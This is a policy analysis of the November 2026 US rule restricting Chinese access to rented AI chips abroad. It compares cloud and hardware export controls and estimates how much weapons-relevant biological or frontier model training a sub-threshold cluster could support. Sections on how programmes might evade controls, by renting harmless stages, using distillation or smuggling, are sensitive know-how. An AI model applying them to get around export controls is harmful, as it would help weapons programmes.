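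### Universities and military institutes

BIS's summary of the rule refers throughout to "companies". State universities, missile institutes and PLA units are not companies in the ordinary sense. If the rule applied only to companies in that sense, it would cover online retailers but not the armed forces, even though BIS justifies it by the danger of weapons and military intelligence.

The rule probably covers Chinese universities too. When BIS describes section 744.24, it refers to "an entity" headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, which would normally include a university. BIS also calls the control a logical extension of the existing licence requirement on purchases, and its May guidance used "entities" for that requirement too. The phrase "ultimate parent company" fits a public body badly, but a university in Xi'an has its own headquarters in China, so it does not need a parent to be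 covered.

Whether a rental needs a licence depends much more on its size than on the wording. No known rental by a Chinese university or military body would clearly have needed one under the new section. Among the known cases, only the University of Science and Technology of China's request for 4,000 A100s would have exceeded the threshold, and its supplier may have run those servers in Hefei, where the chips needed a licence anyway. The PLA's contract with Paratera would have paid for about 230 chips for a year, less than a third of the threshold, and those chips were also apparently in China.

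### The dispute over earlier deployments

The rule's explanation also contains statements about the legal status of data centres that served Chinese companies before November. Morrison Foerster considers these statements open to challenge. An operator that believed it was acting legally in 2025 could now face an argument that it broke the law.

The meaning of the licence requirement that BIS introduced in November 2023 is likely to be disputed. The May guidance describes the requirement as applying to exports "to" entities headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The November rule refers to chips exported "for" them. A tenant in Beijing receives no chips, so it is hard to describe a server that a Malaysian company buys and keeps as an export to the tenant. It is easier to say that the Malaysian company bought the server for the tenant, especially if the tenant paid most of the cost in advance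 and nobody else was going to use it.

Operators have good replies. BIS had told the public since 2009 that remote use was not an export. BIS also calls the November restrictions "new", which would be a strange word for something the law already required. According to the legal note on the May guidance, genuine data-centre operators whose activities complied with the EAR did not have to stop using their chips because of that guidance, "until further notice from BIS". That assurance does not settle whether a particular operator was complying, but it hardly suggests that the whole business was unlawful.

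BIS has a stronger case where the foreign company was little more than a nominal buyer. If the Chinese tenant chose the hardware, financed it, held security over it and was its only user, a court might accept that the tenant was the real end user all along. That argument would be much harder to make about an ordinary cloud company with hundreds of customers, some of them Chinese.

The dispute may also discourage operators from applying by the 90-day deadline. To get a licence, an operator has to tell BIS about its Chinese customers and how much computing they use. If BIS believes that some of those services were illegal from the start, applying could amount to admitting a violation. Operators with the most doubtful arrangements therefore have the most reason not to apply, although BIS presumably wants their information most.

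### Reactions and likely effects

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule on the day it appeared. In the committee's press release, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026), he called it "an important step" and said it would help protect America's lead in AI. The title goes further than the rule does, because Chinese companies can still rent AI chips located in Virginia.

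EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Sets AI Export Controls for Singapore and Global Data Centers* (2026) reported on 17 November that Singapore was reviewing the controls. Later that month, Malaysia advised its data-centre operators about Megaspeed and the other blacklisted companies, but did not tell them to turn away Chinese tenants in general. Both countries have attracted data centres partly because Chinese companies wanted to rent there, and the new requirement applies to their local operators even when no Chinese customer is involved.

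Morrison Foerster expect "major implications for a broad set of industries" and advise companies to consider raising their concerns with BIS, either directly or through trade associations. The comment period ends on 19 January 2027, only 29 days before existing services need licences, so operators cannot count on BIS to change the threshold or explain the counting method before they have to comply. BIS has published FAQs, which it can revise more quickly than the regulation.

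Chinese developers could keep some of their overseas computing under the rule. The data centre operators they rent from can apply for licences, and the developers can look for smaller clusters abroad or larger ones in the United States. The 90-day period also gives any Chinese developer with an overseas cluster a reason to run its most demanding training before 17 February. The rule's full effect would then first appear in models that developers start training after that date, which outsiders may not see until late 2027.

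## How much weapons-relevant work a rented cluster could support

A foreign data centre can rent 758 H100s to Chinese companies without passing the threshold in the November 2026 rule. In one to three months, a customer with that many chips could train a biological model as large as the biggest published ones. Training a general model with 10^26 operations would take more than ten years.

### What counts as weapons-relevant AI

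Armed forces could use almost any software, so "weapons-relevant work" needs a narrower definition. Here it covers general frontier models (the most capable language models), which a military could use to write code or look for security flaws. It also covers scientific models trained on data such as protein or DNA sequences, and systems made for a military task, such as recognising targets in images or simulating the airflow around a missile.

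Weapons-relevant workloads need very different amounts of computing. The research group Epoch AI built a database of 1,196 biology models, nearly all released since September 2024. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* gives training compute of 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP for the few that report it, and puts the largest at about one-hundredth of the compute used for frontier language models. Militaries rarely publish such figures for their own systems, though a model that has to run on a drone is presumably small.

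AI training figures are also a poor guide to how much simulation a cluster could support. Many engineering simulations use 64-bit numbers, on which an H100 is at best about one-fifteenth as fast as on the 16-bit numbers common in AI training. But useful simulations may not need many chips. The institute at Northwestern Polytechnical University that rented A100s for structural and fluid-dynamics work asked for at least 24.

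### What 758 H100s could train

Chips in a training run spend much of their time waiting for data, and *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) treats 40 percent of peak as typical. With the H100's peak of 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, the largest cluster under the threshold would manage:

758 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 3.0 × 10^17 operations per second

3.0 × 10^17 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 7.8 × 10^23 operations in 30 days

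The choice of chip makes little difference for most of the chips the rule covers, because 12,000,000 TPP corresponds to a peak of 7.5 × 10^17 16-bit operations per second on each of them. A B300 cluster with the same TPP would deliver fewer 16-bit operations, because the B300's TPP reflects its unusually high 4-bit speed.

*Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi, Durrant and colleagues) estimates the training compute of the DNA model Evo 2 and several others. The last column shows these estimates divided by the cluster's output.

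| Model | Type | Training FLOP | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evo 1 | DNA | 1.26 × 10^22 | 12 hours |
| xTrimo | Protein | 6.0 × 10^23 | 23 days |
| ESM3, largest version | Protein | 1.07 × 10^24 | 41 days |
| Evo 2, largest version | DNA | 2.25 × 10^24 | 87 days |
| DeepSeek V3 | General language | 3.28 × 10^24 | 4 months |
| Llama 3.1, largest version | General language | 3.64 × 10^25 | Nearly 4 years |
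| Hypothetical frontier model | General language | 10^26 | Over 10 years |

EvolutionaryScale (2024), the company that developed ESM3, gave a matching figure when it launched the model: "1 trillion teraflops", or 10^24 operations.

These times are rough estimates. They leave out some details of how the developers trained each model, as well as failed runs and the experiments that usually come before the final run. A customer that trained with 8-bit numbers could cut the times by up to half.

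The cluster would take about four days to perform 10^23 operations, the former US reporting threshold for biological models. Eight H100s would take a year.

So a threshold set for frontier training does not stop anyone from training a specialised scientific model. The European Union's AI Act has a similar gap. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) finds that the Act's strictest duties do not appear to apply to ESM3. ESM3 falls below the Act's automatic threshold of 10^25 operations, and it produces proteins rather than language, which is the output the official guidelines specify.

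The gap may be wider than they think. They give 1.07 × 10^24 operations as the training total for the smallest version of ESM3, which has 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but Brixi and colleagues list that total for the 98-billion-parameter version. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token, or unit of data. If the small version was trained on the same 771 billion tokens, it needed only about 6.5 × 10^21 operations, which the cluster could do in six hours.

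Some of the known rentals were big enough for models of this kind. Northwestern Polytechnical University's seven-month rental of eight H200s provided nearly five times the computing that Evo 1 took. The Chinese military's contract with Paratera might have bought much more. At 10 yuan an hour for an H800, it would have paid for about 2.8 × 10^24 operations, more than Evo 2 took. But if the chips were A100s at the $1.50 an hour that *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* assumes, the money would have bought about 8 × 10^23 operations, less than ESM3 took. Nobody has reported which chips the contract covered or what the military ran on them.

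### Frontier models and falling requirements

The threshold looks much more effective against general frontier models, although 10^26 operations may overstate what one needs. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, disclosed on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (Radar Digital, 2026) notes that some of these models set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that the total includes later training as well as the initial stage, and quotes Anthropic as saying that many of the models used "considerably less".

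Anthropic did not give a figure for each model, so it is unclear how much less than 10^26 FLOP is enough to train a frontier model. Someone replying to backslashN pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, and guessed 3 × 10^26 for one of them. The 758 H100s would need over 30 years to do that much computation.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said a threshold of 10^26 operations can miss capable models, and since June the company has recommended 10^25 for rules on large AI developers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A cluster just below the BIS threshold would perform 10^25 operations in about 13 months. That is slow for a commercial developer, but a state programme might accept it if it had no competitor releasing a new model every few months.

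The computing needed to reach a fixed level of ability also falls each year as developers find better training methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a 2024 study that estimated it falls by a factor of 2 to 6 a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a factor of about 6. As a check, the paper also compares individual models that reached the same ability with different amounts of computing. This gave yearly reductions by factors of 2 to 400, with a median near 10, but the paper calls the method quite unreliable.

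The next table shows how long the same 758 H100s would take to match a model that needs 10^26 operations today, if the requirement fell at a steady rate.

| Training starts | Requirement halves each year | Falls threefold each year | Falls sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 10.6 years | 10.6 years | 10.6 years |
| In one year | 5.3 years | 3.5 years | 21 months |
| In two years | 2.6 years | 14 months | 4 months |
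| In three years | 16 months | 5 months | 18 days |

At the middle rate, the threshold would add roughly three years to the time a customer needs to match today's frontier models. By then the leading developers would have better models, so the customer would still be behind. Whether that helps the United States depends on how the customer uses the model. A military competing in cyber attack and defense needs a model about as good as its opponent's, while one working on a fixed scientific problem only needs a model good enough to help with that problem.

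The table assumes that the customer learns about each improvement, but developers may keep their methods secret. It also assumes that past rates of improvement will continue. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason for caution. It attributes 72 percent of the measured gains (on a logarithmic scale) to a single change, from the LSTM, an older type of network, to the transformer, which most language models now use. It also finds that the gains depend on the size of the training run, so a rate measured on frontier language models may be too high for a small biology model.

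Falling chip prices add to the effect for a customer with a fixed budget. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year and training methods about three times. Together they cut the cost of a given ability almost fourfold each year. An older forecast by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, implies nearly the same rate, with costs falling about a thousandfold in five years. CNAS expected that only a few companies could afford the most advanced models, while everyone else would soon get the abilities those companies had a few years earlier. BIS would have to keep lowering its threshold to keep restricting the same abilities.

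However, Epoch AI finds that the training compute of the top protein and DNA language models has recently grown by a factor of about 3.7 a year, with a plausible range of 2 to 6. At that rate, a leading model two years after Evo 2 would take about 3 × 10^25 operations to train, which would occupy the 758 H100s for more than three years. The threshold would then begin to restrict the largest models in biology too.

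### Whether computing is what weapons programmes lack

Being able to train a model does not guarantee that the model will be good, much less that its developer can build a weapon. Brixi and colleagues say that Evo 2 took a major engineering effort, including new algorithms to use a large cluster efficiently. They also had to choose the data carefully, because training naively on long stretches of raw genomes gave poor results. They left viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the training data, and the model's results in tests on human viral proteins were effectively random. A developer could use the same 2.25 × 10^24 operations and get a model with quite different abilities.

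Epoch AI concludes that a lack of data holds back biological AI more than a lack of computing power does, and suggests that computing power may matter even less for abilities relevant to misuse. If so, chip controls of any kind are a weak defence against biological weapons, and lowering the TPP threshold would not help much.

Researchers disagree about whether the models themselves add to the danger. Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps and estimate that ESM3 could make four of them easier, though they call this estimate subjective. They also cite Peppin and others, who argued in 2025 that current biological tools are unlikely to raise the real-world risk, and other researchers who think it highly likely that AI will help attackers considerably. Much of this dispute is about small groups with few resources. A state programme already has scientists and laboratories,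 so a model probably offers it less that it couldn't get otherwise, but it is also better able to use the model's output.

The argument that computing power is a limit is stronger for other military AI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, reported on 18 November 2026 that China's military is seeking advanced Nvidia chips for AI-enabled weapons, and that Chinese chips from Huawei and Cambricon still trail American ones. According to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026), the military wants the chips for what it calls "intelligentised warfare", the use of AI in weapons, command systems and logistics.

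The commission's findings show that the military wants better chips, but not that a lack of them has delayed or prevented any weapon. The procurement documents that the CSET researchers McFaul and Bresnick studied do not show this either.

A shortage of AI chips isn't decisive for older types of weapon. China tested its first nuclear bomb in 1964, decades before the chip controls, though faster simulation might help it refine a design. The controls are more likely to affect capabilities that depend on large-scale AI, such as automated cyberattacks or software that helps commanders sift intelligence.

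### The secrecy argument

A weapons programme has good reasons not to use a foreign cloud. It would have to put its code and data on someone else's machines, which police or intelligence services in the host country could search. The provider also records when a customer logs in and how many chips it uses. Those records would show when the programme was busy, which is useful intelligence even if nobody reads its files. If the provider is American, the US government can demand the provider's records.

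If this argument is right, the users who most worry the United States are the least likely to rent chips in Malaysia or Virginia, and cloud restrictions mainly affect companies and universities whose work is less sensitive.

Chinese military buyers seem to want their AI systems isolated from outside networks. IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes procurement notices collected by two committees of the US House of Representatives. In one from May 2026, the buyer asked for four families of Chinese language models to run entirely on an internal military network with no internet access. In July the military wanted DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen to run locally even for help writing medical records. If it will not send medical notes to an outside server, it seems very unlikely to send missile test data to one in Kuala Lumpur.

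The military's contract with Paratera fits the argument too, because renting from a domestic cloud did not expose its work to a foreign government.

Confidential computing weakens the secrecy argument somewhat, because it prevents the provider from reading the customer's code or data. But a Chinese weapons laboratory using it would be relying on a security feature designed by an American company, on hardware in a building the laboratory does not control.

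### Renting only the harmless parts

Much of the computing in a sensitive project may not itself be sensitive, so the secrecy argument would not apply to it. Most of the cost of a large model usually comes from its initial training, often on public data. Anyone watching a customer train a model on published protein sequences would see the same kind of work that many universities do. The customer could then download the weights and do the confidential work on its own machines.

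The confidential part of the work may need far fewer chips. Epoch AI found that about one in five biology models in its database were adapted from existing models by further training on a smaller dataset. A programme with a few dozen chips at home could therefore get considerable value from renting a large cluster for three months without putting anything secret on it.

The provider might identify a weapons programme that rented a cluster, and a government that learned of the rental could start asking what the programme's model was for. Programmes in Iran or North Korea would also have to get around the US Treasury's embargoes on services. A Chinese civilian university could rent far more easily, and would not need to know that anyone planned a military use.

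### Civilian training for later military use

A military that uses civilian models does not have to rent a cluster itself. The models in the procurement notices cited by the House committees come from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Zhipu, Chinese companies whose main business is civilian. One notice from July 2026 called for DeepSeek to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration" on a cyber range, a closed network where personnel practise hacking and defence. The committees did not identify a real operation in which the military had used DeepSeek.

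This means the offshore clusters could matter militarily even if no military user ever logs in to one. Alibaba's subsidiary Apex agreed to rent tens of thousands of Nvidia chips from Megaspeed, and the military has asked for servers that can run Alibaba's Qwen. No public evidence shows that Alibaba trained any version of Qwen on those chips. If it did, the chips could have helped the military without any military work being done in Malaysia, and even a perfect check of the cluster's users would have found only Alibaba.

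Customer checks aimed at military users cannot deal with this problem. The best argument for the broad scope of the November 2026 rule is that it can address the problem by covering all large Chinese customers. However, most of the work the rule restricts is civilian, and it gives the United States no way to distinguish a company that cooperates closely with the military from one whose model the military simply downloaded.

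The House committees tried to show closer cooperation in one case. They reported with "moderate confidence" that visits to Zhipu's headquarters by people associated with a military cyber-intelligence unit indicated a channel between the company and the unit. They did not say what the visitors discussed, and the visits are weak evidence that the company changed how it trained its models to suit the military.

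### Downloaded weights and copied abilities

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on their own hardware. The weights of DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.1 and the smallest version of ESM3 are all available this way. A military user can therefore skip the training, which for Llama 3.1 would take nearly four years on a sub-threshold cluster. Running the model still requires chips, and a large model with thousands of users may need many, but China can use domestic chips for that, as its military's tenders often require.

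The strongest American models are not available for download, and a public model may lack the data that a specialised task needs. Developers can partly overcome these limits with distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. Baptista (2026), in *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*, reported that Chinese researchers had used models from OpenAI and Anthropic in this way. According to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), the investigation drew on more than 80 academic papers and patents and found that researchers at military institutions were using distillation widely. The resulting specialised models can run locally with less computing power than a frontier model requires.

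Papers and patents about defence systems show what researchers tried, but do not prove that the armed forces use those systems. A small model trained to copy a larger one gains only some of its abilities. But a laboratory that works this way needs only a few chips and access to someone else's model, so neither the 12,000,000 TPP threshold nor a check on large cloud customers would affect it.

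## Whether cloud restrictions matter more than controls on the chips themselves

The main argument for prioritizing cloud restrictions is that rental may have been Chinese users' largest source of AI computing power at the end of 2025, ahead of domestic chips, legal imports and smuggling. But the highest estimate of how much they rented is more than ten times the lowest, and restricting rental would achieve little if Chinese companies could buy the same chips. Neither control does much to stop a laboratory that needs only eight chips.

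### Four sources of computing power

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that all the AI chips Chinese users owned or could rent were equivalent to about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. It converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak speed on 8-bit numbers by an H100's. A companion ChinaTalk article estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs and also got about 2.8 million. Its author had not seen the first estimate but admits to a lot of guessing, so the close match may be luck.

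Two other studies allow a comparison. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) covers smuggling, and King's *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) covers rental. All figures below are in H100-equivalents.

| Source | ChinaTalk's estimate | ChinaTalk's range | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | None |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.35 million | Epoch AI: 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
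| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | None |
| Rental outside China | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | King: 670,000 to 9 million, probably near the low end |

The ranges overlap so much that rental may not really have come first.

Legal imports are the easiest to count because Nvidia and AMD are public companies that report their sales. Most of these chips needed no licence when China bought them, since Nvidia had designed them to stay within the export limits at the time. Almost half the total comes from the H20, which is slow at arithmetic but has a lot of memory bandwidth. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for running trained models, so the table understates its value for that purpose.

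In 2026 Nvidia began selling China the much stronger H200 under licence, and then stopped. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports licensed sales of $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said shipments had ended but did not explain why. By then, several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s. About 600,000 more were reportedly sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports.

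That last number is probably too high, unless Nvidia sold most of the stockpile in earlier quarters. Dividing Nvidia's $2.4 billion in sales by 600,000 gives $4,000 a chip, while Northwestern Polytechnical University paid about $60,000 for each of its H200s. If the number is right, the chips in Hong Kong exceed all those China had legally imported by the end of 2025.

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. The first started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that indictments and news reports describe as missing or diverted, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected cases, giving a median of 530,000. This result depends heavily on the share of smuggling that is detected, which Epoch AI puts anywhere between 10 and 80 percent. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might handle, giving a median of 700,000. An earlier estimate by Grunewald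 and Fist for CNAS, the Washington think tank, was 140,000 chips in 2024 alone, with a range of about 20,000 to 800,000.

Huawei makes most of China's domestic AI chips. In a separate study, Epoch AI expects it to produce 1.5 million in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s. That is more than all the Huawei chips in ChinaTalk's count, but less than 4 percent of Nvidia's output that year. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor, and is using up foreign supplies it stockpiled or smuggled. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Its less mature software probably widens the gap in practice.

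King's lower figure for rental comes from reported Chinese deals. The upper figure counts all the chips that anyone could rent, so China's share must be smaller. King started with the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide since 2022 and subtracted chips that nobody rents out, chips sold to China and chips reserved for American AI laboratories, which left 9 million. ChinaTalk's estimate includes an allowance for undiscovered deals. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers how much of their computing serves companies based in China, and none would say.

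### How closing one source affects the others

The clearest example of substitution began in April 2025, when the United States required a licence for the H20. Chinese buyers had already bought about 1.5 million of them. The Financial Times found that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of Nvidia chips into China over roughly the next three months. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents. But the number of smuggled chips rose by only about two-thirds. Much of the increase in computing power came from smugglers switching to the more powerful Blackwell generation, which they might have done without the H20 restriction.

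China's own policy also shifts its companies' demand for Nvidia chips abroad. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, US regulators require Chinese customers to use their H200s inside China, while Beijing has told technology companies to limit Nvidia hardware to their operations abroad. A company that obeys both governments has little use for an H200 licence. It can buy Huawei chips for its data centres at home and rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia.

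The November 2026 rule restricts the Malaysian half of that arrangement. Replacing a million rented H100-equivalents would take more than Huawei's entire 2026 output, most of which presumably has buyers already. Smugglers would have to deliver more in a short time than Epoch AI thinks they delivered in two years. The new licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also makes smuggling harder. If BIS refused most licences, Chinese companies would therefore probably lose a good deal of computing power for at least a year or two. They could avoid much of the loss by renting in the United States, where the rule does not apply.

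### The case for starting with the cloud

Representative Mike Lawler, the sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, has called cloud rental the "weakest link" in US export controls, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026). Representative John Moolenaar's committee on China takes a similar view.

The strongest evidence that cloud restrictions matter more is the quality of the chips available to rent. A Chinese company cannot legally import Blackwell chips, and King reports that H200 licences are capped at 75,000 chips per customer. Until November 2026, Chinese companies could rent chips, including Blackwells, without a cap. In December 2025 the Chinese internet company Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s. Each B200 has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, so the deal covered the equivalent of about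 37,500 H100s.

Rented chips are also easier to use than smuggled ones. Nvidia would not service a large cluster of smuggled chips, whereas a Japanese provider can get help from the company. Many Chinese customers have reserved capacity for five to seven years, according to Tan, and smugglers cannot guarantee access for that long.

BIS adopted much of this reasoning when it announced the November rule, saying that companies should not be able to get round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements". The agency's own officials may not have wanted the change, since the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the text. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

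Supporters of cloud controls also disagree about how much the controls should cover. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* supports Lawler's bill but considers the Senate version, which covers only infrastructure as a service, too narrow. Under the Senate version, a Chinese company could still train its model on a managed platform, where the provider runs the servers and supplies the training tools.

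Individual Chinese renters seem to have enough chips for cloud access to matter. Tan says INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells in Indonesia were enough to adjust a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one, which seems too dismissive. If they were GB200s running at 40 percent of peak, they would perform 10^25 operations in about 50 days and could repeat the training of Llama 3.1's largest version in six months. Tencent's cluster would be several times faster.

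ChinaTalk raises a different doubt, that delays on the connection to China probably prevent large-scale training on rented chips. But the constant traffic in a training run is between chips in the same data centre, and engineers in Beijing only need to send instructions and data. Tan writes that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. It seems more plausible that China's limits on sending users' data abroad are a bigger obstacle, as a reader suggested in a comment on ChinaTalk's article.

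### The case for starting with the chips

A cloud provider can close a customer's account in a day, but nobody can disable an H200 after Nvidia has delivered it to Beijing. If the United States decided that selling H200s had been a mistake, the Chinese companies that each obtained 10,000 would keep them for years. An exporter also can't monitor or limit how much a customer uses the chips after delivery, while a cloud provider can do both, as Lennart Heim and Janet Egan told BIS.

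The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* makes a case for keeping hardware controls. It describes the H200 as far better for training than any other chip available in China, and cites DeepSeek researchers who found that Huawei's Ascend 910C performs about 60 percent as well as an H100. When BIS loosened its policy on such chips in January 2026, it limited a product's total shipments to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American customers, and required an independent American laboratory to test the chips before export. Those conditions limit how many chips arrive and how powerful they are, but they do not let BIS take the chips back.

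Hardware controls also reach some military users that cloud controls miss. Tan points out that autonomous weapons and real-time battlefield decisions need chips on the spot. A drone, for example, cannot depend on a data centre in Johor. Secret programmes also have good reasons to avoid renting chips from a foreign provider.

Cloud controls also depend on hardware controls. BIS can restrict a data centre in Japan only because it controls the supply of its chips. If China could make enough good chips to fill that data centre, the operator could ignore BIS. Chinese companies would also have less need to rent Blackwells if they could buy them freely.

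The main weakness in this case is that customers keep what they made after a rental ends. If a developer downloads a model's weights before the provider closes its account, it loses only the computing power for its next model. Legal restrictions also take effect more slowly than a provider can close an account. The November rule gave existing services 90 days, long enough for many training runs. And the smuggling estimates suggest that hardware controls let many chips through. If Epoch AI's median estimate is right, smugglers brought China more computing power than it imported legally.

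*Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* (Wessner, 2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that export controls can delay China but cannot secure lasting American leadership. It recommends combining targeted restrictions with sustained investment in American innovation. If that is right, whether cloud restrictions matter more than chip controls is less important than how the United States uses the delay.

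### The case for supervised access

The third position is that Chinese companies should keep renting American chips where the United States can watch them. Tan suggests that reasoning like this may explain why Washington has long failed to regulate rentals. BIS under President Biden chose not to require licences for remote use, and the Trump administration continued that policy until November 2026.

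The United States can use the threat of cutting off rented computing as leverage only until it carries out the threat. Tan warns that it "can pull this lever only once". Cutting off access early could do the United States more harm than good, because China can retaliate. In 2025, China imposed sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics and weapons need, partly because the United States had extended its Entity List restrictions to majority-owned subsidiaries and partly because of American tariffs. Both governments then suspended their restrictions for a year. China could limit exports again, since it makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, which American defence companies need.

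Advocates of cloud controls draw the opposite conclusion about leverage, arguing that an offer to sell H200s to Chinese companies is worth little in negotiations until those companies can no longer rent Blackwells. Beijing's cool response to the H200 fits this argument, but Beijing also wants its companies to buy from Huawei, which would explain the response just as well. One test will be whether China lets in more H200s after existing offshore services start to need licences in February 2027.

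The November rule also leaves some leverage. BIS reviews applications case by case, so it can approve some Chinese customers and refuse others, or change its mind during a negotiation. Tan similarly argues that Lawler's bill could serve as a threat even if BIS never wrote regulations under it.

Nvidia's argument is mainly commercial. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) quotes Jensen Huang, then chief executive, as saying in April that giving up the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country". According to Tan, the company contends that broad access ties foreign developers to American technology. Huang was arguing for chip sales, so a rental-only policy would not satisfy Nvidia, but the same reasoning applies to rentals, because a Chinese engineer who rents Nvidia chips writes software for them rather than for Huawei's.

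Letting Chinese companies rent chips abroad probably doesn't slow Huawei much at present. Huawei cannot get enough memory to make many more chips, so extra customers would mostly lengthen its waiting list. Beijing is already pushing companies toward domestic suppliers, whether or not they can rent abroad. The argument that renting abroad slows Huawei is stronger over five or ten years, because revenue pays for research and a large base of users improves software.

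Foreign data centres might also turn to Chinese chips if American rules become too troublesome. Tan takes this seriously because colocation in Southeast Asia is growing quickly, but adds that Chinese suppliers have very few chips to export. Malaysian operators therefore have little alternative to American chips for now.

Supervised access may also help American intelligence agencies, because the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets them collect information from US cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Tan thinks Chinese companies mostly rent computing power outside the US because they know this. If so, the customers that accept American supervision may be those with the least to hide.

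Supervising access also depends on knowing who the customers are, and American providers still have no general duty to check the identity of their foreign customers. The rule's gap for servers in Virginia could make sense as a way to bring Chinese tenants within reach of American courts and investigators, but without customer checks it mostly gives them another place to rent chips.

### What chip location verification can show

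One way to do the location tracking proposed in the Chip Security Act is to measure how long a chip takes to respond to a message.

Suppose that a trusted server in Kuala Lumpur sends a random number to an H200 that should be in the same city. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back. Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the time for the round trip sets a limit on the distance:

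maximum distance = round-trip time × speed of light ÷ 2

If the reply arrives in 4 milliseconds, the chip is at most 4 × 300 ÷ 2 = 600 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,750 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a reply from Shanghai would take at least 25 milliseconds. A fast reply proves that the chip is not in Shanghai, provided that nobody has copied its key. A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can delay a reply from a nearby chip. A smuggler can also disconnect the chip so that it never replies. Officials would then know which chips to look for, but would still have to search for them in person.

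Regular location checks would probably have helped the Megaspeed investigation by narrowing down where the company's chips were. Epoch AI cites a report that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia's own checks accounted for about 86,000. The other 50,000 might have been in China, in a warehouse or on their way to a data centre. Epoch AI accepts that possibly none of the chips reached China. Nvidia has said that it found no evidence of diversion, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

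Location checks would not reveal who rents chips from Megaspeed. A chip in Kuala Lumpur responds in the same 4 milliseconds whether the tenant is a Malaysian bank or an AI developer in Beijing, because the tenant's distance doesn't affect the measurement. An investigator would need the provider's customer records to identify the renter. The checks would still help a little by showing how many chips the provider has, and so how many it should be able to explain the use of.

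They could even increase rental. If tracking made smuggling riskier, some buyers would look for chips they could use legally where they stood.

### A civilian laboratory, a military institute and a sanctioned state

For a Chinese company that trains frontier language models, further restrictions on the cloud now matter more than further restrictions on chips. Such a company needs thousands of recent processors for months at a time. Hardware controls already stop it from buying Blackwells, and smuggling enough complete racks for a large cluster would be slow and risky. It can rent offshore clusters instead, and it can tolerate some American scrutiny when it does, since it sells its models to the public and often publishes the weights. Losing those clusters would therefore hurt its ability to train models.

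That ranking would reverse if the United States gave up its hardware controls. The company could then import as many Blackwells as Beijing allowed and would have little reason to mind the cloud rule. If the United States dropped only the cloud rule, the company would again have rented Blackwells abroad and weaker chips at home, as it did in 2025. The hardware controls are therefore more important overall, even though the cloud restrictions have more room for improvement.

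A military institute with a small specialised model may need only 8 or 24 chips, and it would rather keep them in its own building. ChinaTalk's figures imply that Chinese users owned about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Controls could halve that stock and still leave plenty for the institute. Epoch AI notes that selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, and the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors selling them there in 2024, many of which received dozens of chips a month.

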